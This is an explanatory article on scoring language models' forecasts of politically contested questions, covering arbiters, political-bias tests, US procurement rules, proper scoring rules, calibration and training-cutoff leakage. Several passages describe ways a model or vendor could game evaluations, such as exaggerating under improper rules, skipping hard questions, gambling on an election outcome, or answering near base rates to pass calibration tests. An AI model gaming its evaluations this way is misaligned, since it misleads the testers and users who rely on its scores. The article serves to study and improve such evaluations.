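# Scoring AI calibration on contested empirical questions that resolve after the training cutoff

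## Judging an AI's truthfulness when people dispute the facts

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes text in reply to a question or an instruction. People ask these models political questions, many of which concern facts rather than values. One way to check a model's answers is to score its forecasts. A tester asks the model how probable some disputed event is, waits for the outcome, and compares the model's probability with it. This works only if the answer was not in the model's training data, so testers use questions whose answers became known after the training cutoff, the date when that data should end.

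A contested empirical question has a factual answer, and people's expectations about that answer divide along political lines. One example is whether a new US tariff, a tax on imported goods, will raise consumer prices. Opponents of the tariff expect shops to pass the tax on to their customers, while supporters expect foreign exporters to absorb it or domestic producers to replace the imports. Measurement won't settle whether the tariff is a good policy, because that depends partly on how much a person values factory jobs against cheap goods.

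Suppose a model answers that prices will probably rise after a tariff. To mark the answer right or wrong, an examiner needs an arbiter, a person or institution whose judgement of a disputed fact is treated as the truth for the test. If the arbiter is an economist known to oppose tariffs, the tariff's supporters will conclude, with some justification, that the test measures agreement with the economist.

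Disputed facts make it hard to judge whether a model is truthful, meaning that what it says is true. Truthfulness differs from honesty, which means saying what one believes. A model that learns a false claim from its training text and repeats it in good faith is honest but untruthful. An examiner could in principle check a model's honesty without knowing any economics, by comparing what it says with what its internal workings indicate it believes. Checking its truthfulness about tariffs and prices requires some access to the facts.

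### The usual arbiters

Fact-checking organisations' verdicts on public statements can serve as answer keys, but they rest on the judgement of a few editors, who also choose which statements to check. A reader who dislikes a verdict can attribute it to the editors' politics.

Expert consensus spreads the judgement over more people, but experts can be overconfident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting predictions from specialists in politics and economics. In a conversation with Nathan Labenz, *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he said roughly that when experts were 85% confident of something, it happened 65% or 70% of the time. Tetlock does not think experts are useless, and economists may well do better on tariffs than Sovietologists did on the Kremlin. Still, agreement among experts is weak evidence of accuracy until someone has checked their past predictions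 against what happened.

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes a more careful version in Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*. He would let neither AI companies nor the government do the judging. He argues that companies lack the expertise and have commercial interests, and that a government that rules on individual AI answers is moving toward controlling information. Forum AI, a firm that Hall advises, has instead assembled a bipartisan panel of experts and uses their judgements to train AI judges. A balanced panel addresses the complaint that one party picked the experts, but it is still an arbiter because the test treats its view as the truth.

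Official statistics seem better for judging the tariff claim, since nobody's opinion of tariffs affects how a price index is calculated. But the government whose policy is in dispute also employs the statisticians. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the US consumer price index, after a weak jobs report. Anyone who suspects political pressure on the bureau now has a reason, good or bad, to doubt its figures.

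### Tests of equal treatment

OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests that check whether a model treats both political sides alike, so graders never have to decide which side is right.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for help with the same topic from opposing political positions, such as an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one defending Republican healthcare policy. An AI grader rates whether the model engaged equally well with both requests, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused. On the first and main measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

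OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models on about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from an angry liberal phrasing to an angry conservative one. An AI model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly charged conservative ones did.

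These are useful tests of conduct. OpenAI's researchers point out that an answer can be slanted through selection and framing even when each fact in it is correct, and a fact-checker would miss that. But tests of conduct can also miss factual errors. Suppose a model is asked to make the case for the tariff and then the case against it. It writes three careful paragraphs each time, predicting first that prices will fall by 5% and then that they will rise by 20%. If prices then rise by 1%, both answers were badly wrong, but the pair could still earn full marks for equal treatment.

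An accurate model could also lose points, because Anthropic's grader checks for evidence of similar strength on each side, and on some disputed questions the evidence is stronger on one side. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, but the paired prompts do not measure it.

Such tests still need judges. Anthropic's researchers concede that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Their main grader and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% in a similar exercise with human graders. The two AI graders' disagreements were partly about definition. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude Appendix*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but failed to do what the user had asked. In OpenAI's test, someone has to decide where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" before a grader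 can penalise one-sided coverage, and on tariffs that decision is close to the original dispute.

A third approach is to ask users. In research summarised by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change in the prompt moved many models towards answers that users trusted more. This is useful to a company that wants customers of both parties, but the trusted answers may not have been more accurate.

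### What the US government asks for

In December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), instructed federal agencies to write two principles into their contracts for language models. His memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), carries out a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI". Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that do not distort their answers to fit an ideological dogma. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their procurement policies. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

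The memorandum contains no metric, named test or passing score for either principle. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. An agency that wants more reassurance may ask for the vendor's own bias evaluations. Vought's only example of these is testing pairs of prompts on political topics. The agency may also ask for benchmark scores on qualities such as honesty or accuracy, but Vought names no benchmark. He also excluded the development of general-purpose testing standards from the memorandum's scope.

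Agencies have had to fill the gap themselves. The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contractors to test for ideological bias, using prompt pairs and ambiguous questions where feasible. For truth-seeking, it calls for "evaluation on appropriate benchmarks" and leaves the contractor to choose them. Payment depends on compliance with both principles. The department has at least an outline of a method for testing equal treatment, but none for testing truthfulness. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached roughly the same point.

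The General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, tried to go further with a draft clause in June 2026 that required models to be truthful and neutral. The reactions in NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban* were mostly hostile. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called the proposal "infeasible", partly because language models are probabilistic and nobody can guarantee their accuracy. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, asked how anyone could enforce such a term when political views colour what people take to be true, and suggested that the party in power might end up deciding what counted as true. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, disagreed. He thought the companies fully understood the contract, and asked whether an AI would give the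 same information as a textbook. That standard works for settled facts such as the boiling point of water, but for a forecast of next year's prices someone would first have to choose which source to use as the textbook.

The agency partly retreated. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government keeps the right to run automated assessments of a model's bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend its use at any time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the slimmer clause leaves less room for political abuse (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon issued a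 memorandum reminding its buyers that compliance is mandatory and giving them templates for requesting vendors' documentation (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The duty to acknowledge uncertainty is one part of the truth-seeking principle that testers can measure. A model that assigns 95% probability to its answer on every disputed question but is right 60% of the time has failed in that duty, whichever party its mistakes favour. To detect this failure, a tester needs the model's probabilities and the actual outcomes.

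### From Cold War experts to forecasting tournaments

Tetlock met the same problem with human experts. In the *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls American experts arguing about Soviet politics in 1984. Liberals feared that President Reagan was pushing the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Then Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and began reforms that almost nobody had foreseen. Both camps still felt vindicated. Conservatives said American pressure had forced the change, and liberals said the failing Soviet economy would have brought it about anyway.

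The experts had phrased their predictions in ways that protected them from being proved wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on the context, so no event can contradict it. Experts whose predictions failed could also say that the event had almost happened, or that it still would. To prevent this, Tetlock had them give numerical probabilities on questions with checkable answers. He promised 284 experts anonymity to secure their cooperation, gathered about 29,000 predictions from them, and published the results in 2005. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models.

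From 2011 to 2013, a research agency of the US intelligence services then ran a public tournament in which five research programmes forecast more than 200 questions, on topics such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best methods for combining many people's forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Tetlock also saw a benefit beyond accuracy. In *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015), he describes tournaments as a way to reduce the "escape clauses" open to people in a policy debate.

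The economist and columnist Tim Harford observes that language models, like the experts, are good at producing plausible explanations. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), he therefore sees forecasting as a test of the models' general judgement, because it asks them questions that nobody can yet answer. The procedure has five steps when applied to the tariff.

1. Write the question and its criteria. The claim about the tariff might become: "Will the US consumer price index for December 2027 stand more than 3% above its level of December 2026, according to the first figure that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes?" The criteria should also cover awkward cases, such as a cancelled release.
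2. Record the probability. The model gives a number, say 70%, and the tester stores it with the date. "Might" is not an acceptable answer.
3. Wait until the bureau publishes the figure.
4. Resolve the question. Someone reads the figure and declares the answer to be yes or no under the criteria.
5. Score the probability with a formula that gives a forecaster no reason to report anything but its real estimate. The tester repeats the exercise over many questions, because a single "no" does not refute a forecast of 70%.

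Nobody has to rule on the economics of tariffs. The two sides can agree to use the index before either knows which side the result will favour, which is much easier than accepting a verdict afterwards. But somebody chose the index and the 3% threshold, and somebody at the bureau computes the figure. Prices also rise for reasons unrelated to tariffs, so the two sides could still argue over what a "yes" means, as liberals and conservatives did over Gorbachev. The proposal removes the need for an arbiter only if these choices are easier to agree on than the claim itself.

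## Calibration and the rules for scoring probabilities

A single "no" does not refute a 70% forecast, so a tester has to judge a model on many forecasts and needs a formula to score them. Some common formulas favour forecasters who exaggerate, and others give perfect scores to forecasters who know nothing.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster uses. To check this, a tester sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten percentage points wide, and computes each bin's average forecast and the share of its questions that resolved "yes". A reliability diagram plots that share against the average forecast, and a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Tetlock's experts, who were right 65%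 or 70% of the time when they were 85% confident, would have a point 15 or 20 percentage points below the diagonal.

Expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin counting in proportion to the forecasts it holds:

Expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ/n) × |ȳₖ − xₖ|

n is the total number of forecasts, nₖ is the number in bin k, xₖ is the average forecast in that bin, and ȳₖ is the share of the bin's questions that resolved "yes". A perfect score is zero.

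The measured calibration error depends on how the tester draws the bins. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every second day and a forecaster who says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one. With a separate bin for each forecast value, the calibration error is 25 percentage points. With a single bin for all the forecasts, the average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 50%, so the calibration error is zero. Narrow bins hold fewer forecasts, so their observed frequencies vary more by chance. If a forecaster correctly assigns an 80% probability to each of 40 independent events, there is slightly less than a 10% chance that 28 or fewer will happen, which would make the forecaster look overconfident by at least ten percentage points.

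### The Brier score and why it is proper

A scoring rule grades each forecast separately, so it needs no bins. Glenn Brier published the best-known one in 1950, for weather forecasts, and remarked that forecasters could not game it, according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021). The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

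Brier's remark anticipates what statisticians now call propriety. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Some rules that look sensible are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, gives an example in which the score is the probability that the forecaster assigned to whatever happened. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will show a six. The honest answer, 17%, scores 0.72 on average. An answer of 5% scores 0.80 on average, so forecasters can do better by reporting a more extreme probability than they believe.

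The proof that the Brier score is proper is short. Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes and q the probability it reports. If the forecaster's belief is correct, the event happens with probability p, which gives a score of (1 − q)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, which gives a score of q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= q² − 2pq + p
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

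If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, their expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The report affects only the second term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report gives the lowest expected score. For example, a forecaster who believes 70% expects to score 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.25 by reporting 90%.

Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, lacks this property, since it gives the same credit for 51% as for 99%. Mean absolute error, which leaves out the squaring, is worse, because a forecaster who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 70% and only 0.30 from reporting 100%.

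In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed a "Brier Index", equal to (1 − √Brier) × 100%. Perfect foresight scores 100%, and always answering 50% scores 50%. They first wrote that the index was proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score does, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after two readers objected. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute error, so forecasters can raise their expected score by reporting probabilities more extreme than they believe. The gap between the best report and the honest one shrinks as the number of questions grows, and is already very small with ten independent questions.

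A scoring rule's incentives matter even for a language model, which collects no prize, because developers choose between versions of a model by their scores, and some train models on the score directly. An improper rule would leave them with models that exaggerate. A proper rule also gives the tester a measure of error that is neutral between the parties. If the real chance of an event is 60%, forecasts of 50% and 70% both have an expected Brier score 0.01 worse than a forecast of 60%, whichever side would have welcomed the event. For the same reason, the Brier score cannot show in which direction a model errs, so a test for political lean has to use signed errors.

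### Confident mistakes

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is zero if the forecaster gave that outcome 100% and negative otherwise, so higher is better. It is also proper. The expected score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is highest at q = p, the only point where its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero.

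The two rules differ most in how they treat a forecaster who is nearly certain and wrong.

| Forecast | Brier score if right | Brier score if wrong | Log score if right | Log score if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |

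The Brier penalty on a yes-or-no question is at most 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit. Suppose 99 of 100 questions resolve "yes". A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 99% every time has a Brier score of 0.0099, almost the same as the 0.0100 for a model that assigns 99.9%. Their average logarithmic scores are −0.056 and −0.070, so the second is 25% worse. A tester who cares whether a model can distinguish a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-1,000 risk should therefore prefer the logarithmic score. Metaculus uses it for this reason, to encourage good forecasts of rare events with large consequences. To keep scores finite, Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

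The logarithmic score's severity becomes a drawback when the answer key contains mistakes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for questions resolved by an AI search tool. If 2% of answers are wrong at random, an event with a true probability of 0.1% has about a 2.1% chance of being recorded as a "yes", and a forecaster who honestly reports 0.1% will occasionally take a very large penalty. Paleka and colleagues show that forecasters can then improve their expected logarithmic score by keeping their forecasts away from 0% and 100%. In their simplified case, where true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the best limits for a 2% error rate are about 4% and 96%.

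The Brier score imposes a milder penalty but has the same weakness in principle. A proper scoring rule rewards an honest forecast of the recorded answer, which matches an honest forecast of the event only if the record is right. Random errors in the record only make good forecasters look overconfident. But if the errors consistently favoured one party, forecasters who anticipated them would outscore those who predicted the events correctly.

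### Taking the Brier score apart

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score is the sum of three components:

Brier = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) writes them out in full, with ȳ standing for the base rate, the share of all the questions that come out "yes":

- Miscalibration is (1/n) Σ nₖ(xₖ − ȳₖ)², the average squared gap between the forecasts in a bin and the frequency of "yes" in that bin.
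- Discrimination is (1/n) Σ nₖ(ȳₖ − ȳ)². It is large when events that received high probabilities happened much more often than events that received low ones. The formula subtracts it because a lower Brier score is better.
- Uncertainty is ȳ(1 − ȳ). It depends on the questions alone and peaks at 0.25, when half of them come out "yes".

The equation is exact when all the forecasts in a bin are equal, and approximate when a bin covers a range.

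Suppose 40 of 100 questions come true, so that uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Forecaster A says 40% every time. All of A's forecasts fall in one bin, where exactly 40% of the events happen, so miscalibration is zero. Discrimination is also zero, because A gives every question the same probability. Forecaster B says 80% on 40 questions, of which 28 (70%) happen, and 20% on the other 60, of which 12 (20%) happen. B's 20% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the 80% forecasts are 10 percentage points too high.

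| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.004 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.060 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.184 |

A test of calibration alone would rank A first, but B's forecasts would be more useful to anyone who had to act on these questions, because only B's separate likely events from unlikely ones.

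Paleka and colleagues make the same point with a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five wins, so 20% of the 10% forecasts come true, and the better-informed forecaster has the worse calibration. The Brier score correctly ranks the informed forecaster ahead, with 0.0085 against 0.0099.

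Miscalibration is also the easier fault to repair. Replacing each of B's 80% forecasts with 70% would remove the miscalibration and lower B's score to 0.180. Relabelling can't help A, whose forecasts don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. Foster and Hart prove that such repairs work even while forecasting is under way. Each time the forecaster says 80%, a corrector substitutes the share of earlier 80% forecasts that came true. In the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the amount of the miscalibration, whatever the pattern of outcomes.

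Calibration still matters, because someone who asks a model about tariffs and reads "80%" will take the number at face value and cannot look up how often the model's earlier 80% forecasts came true. A tester should report both calibration and discrimination. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues plot miscalibration against discrimination in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*.

### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

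Forecaster A knew the base rate, but a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing it. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in the 1990s that a procedure exists that guarantees long-run calibration on any sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent who has seen all the previous forecasts and wants the forecaster to fail. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected their paper outright because the result "cannot be true". The paper was published seven years after the result was first reported.

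Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who decides each day's weather. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy, including the probabilities behind any random choices, could easily be calibrated by announcing each day's true probability of rain, rounded to the nearest value on a grid. Over many days, the frequencies would match the forecasts. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might use. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that in a finite game where both players may randomise, a good reply to each strategy implies a single strategy that does as well against all of them. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing the rainmaker's. Hart shows that N³ forecasts are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N, so 1,000 forecasts are enough for an error of ten percentage points.

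The proof does not construct the strategy, but others have found simple ones. In one, the forecaster tracks how often it has rained after each possible forecast. The forecaster then finds two neighbouring values, such as 30% and 40%, where it has rained more than 30% of the time after the lower forecast and less than 40% of the time after the higher one, and picks between them at random so that the errors tend to cancel. The choice must be random because, as *U-Calibration* (2023) notes, an opponent can always defeat a fixed rule by choosing "no" whenever the forecast is 50% or more and "yes" whenever it is less.

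Language models in a typical test could not use this trick, because it requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast, and a model usually answers hundreds of questions before any of them resolves. The theorem still shows that a good calibration result proves little. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be judged by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone, and *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) repeats the warning that calibration cannot distinguish expertise from uninformative procedures.

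For US agencies that must buy models which "acknowledge uncertainty", a more ordinary danger than a randomising forecaster is that a vendor could pass a calibration test by having its model give every disputed question a probability near the base rate. The model would never be overconfident, but its users would learn nothing about tariffs, crime or immigration. A pooled calibration figure can also hide a political slant. If a model gives 70% to each of 100 claims, 50 that Democrats favour and 50 that Republicans favour, and 30 of the first group and 40 of the second come true, it is perfectly calibrated overall, even though its probabilities were 10 points too high for the first group and 10 points too low for the second.

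### When forecasters answer different questions

B's score of 0.184 is hard to interpret unless we know the questions. Suppose another forecaster gives a 5% probability to each of 100 rare events, and five of them happen. That forecaster scores 0.0475 despite knowing no more than A did.

The simplest correction is to compare each forecaster with someone who always states the base rate. On B's questions that person scores 0.24, so B's error is 23% lower. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used this comparison on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. On the questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025, always stating the base rate scored about 0.216. Four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192 on the same questions, which is less impressive than it looks beside the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The comparison is slightly unfair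 to forecasters, because they have to guess the base rate, while the tester calculates it after the outcomes are known.

The base rate of a whole set also doesn't show which questions in it were hard. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events that happen 5% of the time and 50 that are close to coin flips. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no insight into the others scores 0.125. A forecaster with no insight into the rare events who lowers the score on the close questions from 0.25 to 0.15 does better, at about 0.099. The close questions have the most effect on the average, so a political test with many close elections would mostly measure skill at forecasting elections.

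If all forecasters answer the same questions, these effects apply to them equally. Models on AI leaderboards rarely answer the same questions, because companies keep releasing new models, and a new model can only forecast what is still undecided. *An IRT forecasting model*, which adapts methods from educational testing to estimate skill and difficulty together, points out that a forecaster's mean Brier score depends on which events the forecaster chooses. A model could therefore improve its average by declining to answer the hardest political questions.

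ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, handles this with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Each fortnightly round has 250 questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, and 250 that software generates from datasets such as economic series and conflict records (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). The two halves need different difficulty adjustments.

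For market questions, the benchmark measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market price, which is already a public forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) traces the calculation through the benchmark's code. Superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate tournament records, answered a set of questions in July 2024. On the 57 market questions that have since resolved, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. The benchmark subtracts the market's score from theirs, which gives −0.0173. Anyone who submitted the market price of the day would get exactly zero. Because forecasters cannot normally affect the market's score, subtracting it does not change their incentive to be honest.

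Dataset questions have no market, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' own results. It uses a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as the sum of a number for the question and a number for the forecaster, and finds the numbers that fit best. Suppose an old model scores 0.09 on one set of questions, a new model scores 0.17 on a separate set, and a third model answers both, scoring 0.10 on the old model's questions and 0.20 on the new model's. The new model ranks above the old one despite its higher (worse) score, because it beat the third model by 0.03 and the old model beat it by only 0.01.

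The comparison then depends on the intermediate model. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so their relative ranking was extrapolated entirely through other models. Good Judgment presses this objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound and also applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

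Subtraction also assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everybody. Dominus finds that when the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's error rises by only about two thirds of a unit, so the adjustment favors forecasters who happen to receive harder market questions. The effect was negligible for the superforecasters. Despite this flaw, the adjusted score ranked forecasters better than the raw Brier score did in the institute's simulations, which Dominus reports. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for the raw score.

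Metaculus faces a similar problem because its users pick their own questions, so it compares each forecaster with the others. Its Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. If three people say 60%, 80% and 90% and the event happens, their Peer scores are about −35, +9 and +26. The scores on each question add up to zero, so nobody gains merely by choosing questions on which everyone does well. In the same simulations, the Peer score reached a correlation of 0.81.

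A Peer score, however, depends on who else is forecasting. A mediocre forecaster scores well against bad ones, and when all the participants give the same wrong forecast, they all score zero. This is a real risk with contested questions. If every leading model had absorbed the same political slant from similar training text, comparing the models with one another would not expose it, but comparing them with the base rate or a market might.

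### Playing for first place

A proper scoring rule encourages honest probabilities from a forecaster who wants to maximise their expected score. A contest that rewards only the winner changes that goal, because coming second is no better than coming last, and a forecaster can gain by taking risks. Sempere and Lawsen found in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Metaculus tournaments which paid the top few places gave people a reason to distort their probabilities. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest later admitted that he had chosen his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one.

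Paleka and colleagues describe how this could work in a test of AI models. Suppose a forecaster in September 2024 is given a list of questions about 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster estimates each probability twice, once for a Republican victory and once for a Democratic one, and averages the two, weighted by each party's chance of winning. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain.

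Their worked example uses coin flips, but it also applies to the election. Suppose each party has an even chance of winning, and each of many policy questions has a two-thirds chance of resolving "yes" if the Republicans win and a one-third chance if the Democrats win. The honest forecaster says 50% on every policy question and gets an average logarithmic score of −0.69 whoever wins. A gambler who bets on the Republicans says 67% on every policy question, and can expect −0.64 if they win and −0.87 if they lose. That averages −0.75, so gambling lowers the expected score. But if another gambler bets on the Democrats, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster, even though the honest forecaster has the best expected score of the three.

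This can happen without anyone gambling deliberately. Paleka and colleagues doubt that current models answer consistently enough to carry out such a strategy. But a leaderboard with dozens of models will include some that overrate the Republicans' chances and some that overrate the Democrats', and after the election one group will rise to the top. Readers may then mistake a political slant that happened to match that year's result for forecasting skill.

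Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score and given less weight to closely related questions. The site calls this method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. The questions need to be independent because squaring rewards risk. A guaranteed total of 10 points earns 100 shares of the prize, while an even chance of 0 or 20 earns 200 on average. A forecaster can only take a gamble that large if many answers depend on the same event.

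Adding more questions about 2025 would not solve the problem, since the same election would affect them too. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, moving both the forecast dates and the outcome dates, so that the result of any one election is uncertain in only one period. For a test of political questions, the periods should include elections that different parties won.

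## Questions whose answers the model cannot have seen

Suppose a tester asks a model whether some past tariff raised prices. The model's training text probably includes economists' studies of that tariff, so the model can repeat their conclusion without weighing any evidence. A correct answer reveals little about its judgement. Scoring the answer also requires an arbiter again, because the answer key rests on somebody's conclusion too. Asking about events after the training cutoff avoids both problems.

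A model's probabilities also don't measure its forecasting ability when it remembers the outcome. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model asked today who will win the 2022 football World Cup names Argentina with near-certainty. The Brier score would count that as an almost perfect forecast.

### Live tests and backtests

In a live test, forecasters record their probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes. In a backtest, they answer questions about events that have already happened, while the tester tries to keep later information from them. Leakage is any route through which that information reaches the model.

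Live tests are more trustworthy but slow. A question about consumer prices in December 2027 can't be scored until January 2028. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) observes that the questions are also single-use. Once the answer is public, next year's model can't take the same test, and the old model would find different web pages if it searched again.

A backtest can score thousands of forecasts in a day and costs little to repeat. But the supply of usable questions is shrinking. Paleka and colleagues note that cutoffs have moved closer to release dates and that developers replace their models sooner, which leaves fewer months between a model's cutoff and the day of the test. Most of the remaining questions are short-term. If developers began updating their models continuously, there might be no usable questions left.

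According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), most claims that AI systems match the best human forecasters came from backtests, and large live tests had not reliably reproduced them by May 2026. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed parity based on a live test.

### Training cutoffs are approximate

Developers publish a cutoff to warn users that a model's knowledge may be out of date, but they do not guarantee that the training data contain nothing later. Paleka and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model reported no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15, although the official announcement did not come until November 8. This suggests that the training data included material from after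 the stated cutoff, but the answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

A model can also learn later information after its main training, when developers adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. A company can also supply such information in the system prompt, the instructions it places before each conversation. Anthropic reportedly used the Claude app's system prompt to tell a model with a November 2024 cutoff that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025.

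Leaving a few months between the training cutoff and the earliest outcome reduces the risk that the model has seen the answers. The safe choice is to use only outcomes that occur after the model's release date, because a finished model cannot contain anything that happened later. Nearly all developers leave a model's weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged under the same version name. The tester still has to check the system prompt and control any access to search, since either could reveal the answers.

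In their Polymarket backtest, Li and colleagues misclassified some markets as post-cutoff. They treated markets that resolved on or after June 30, 2025 as post-cutoff for every model, and excluded those from the six months before as a buffer. But they list a January 2026 cutoff for one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the 1,152 markets it answered in the post-cutoff set, only 664 resolved after its cutoff.

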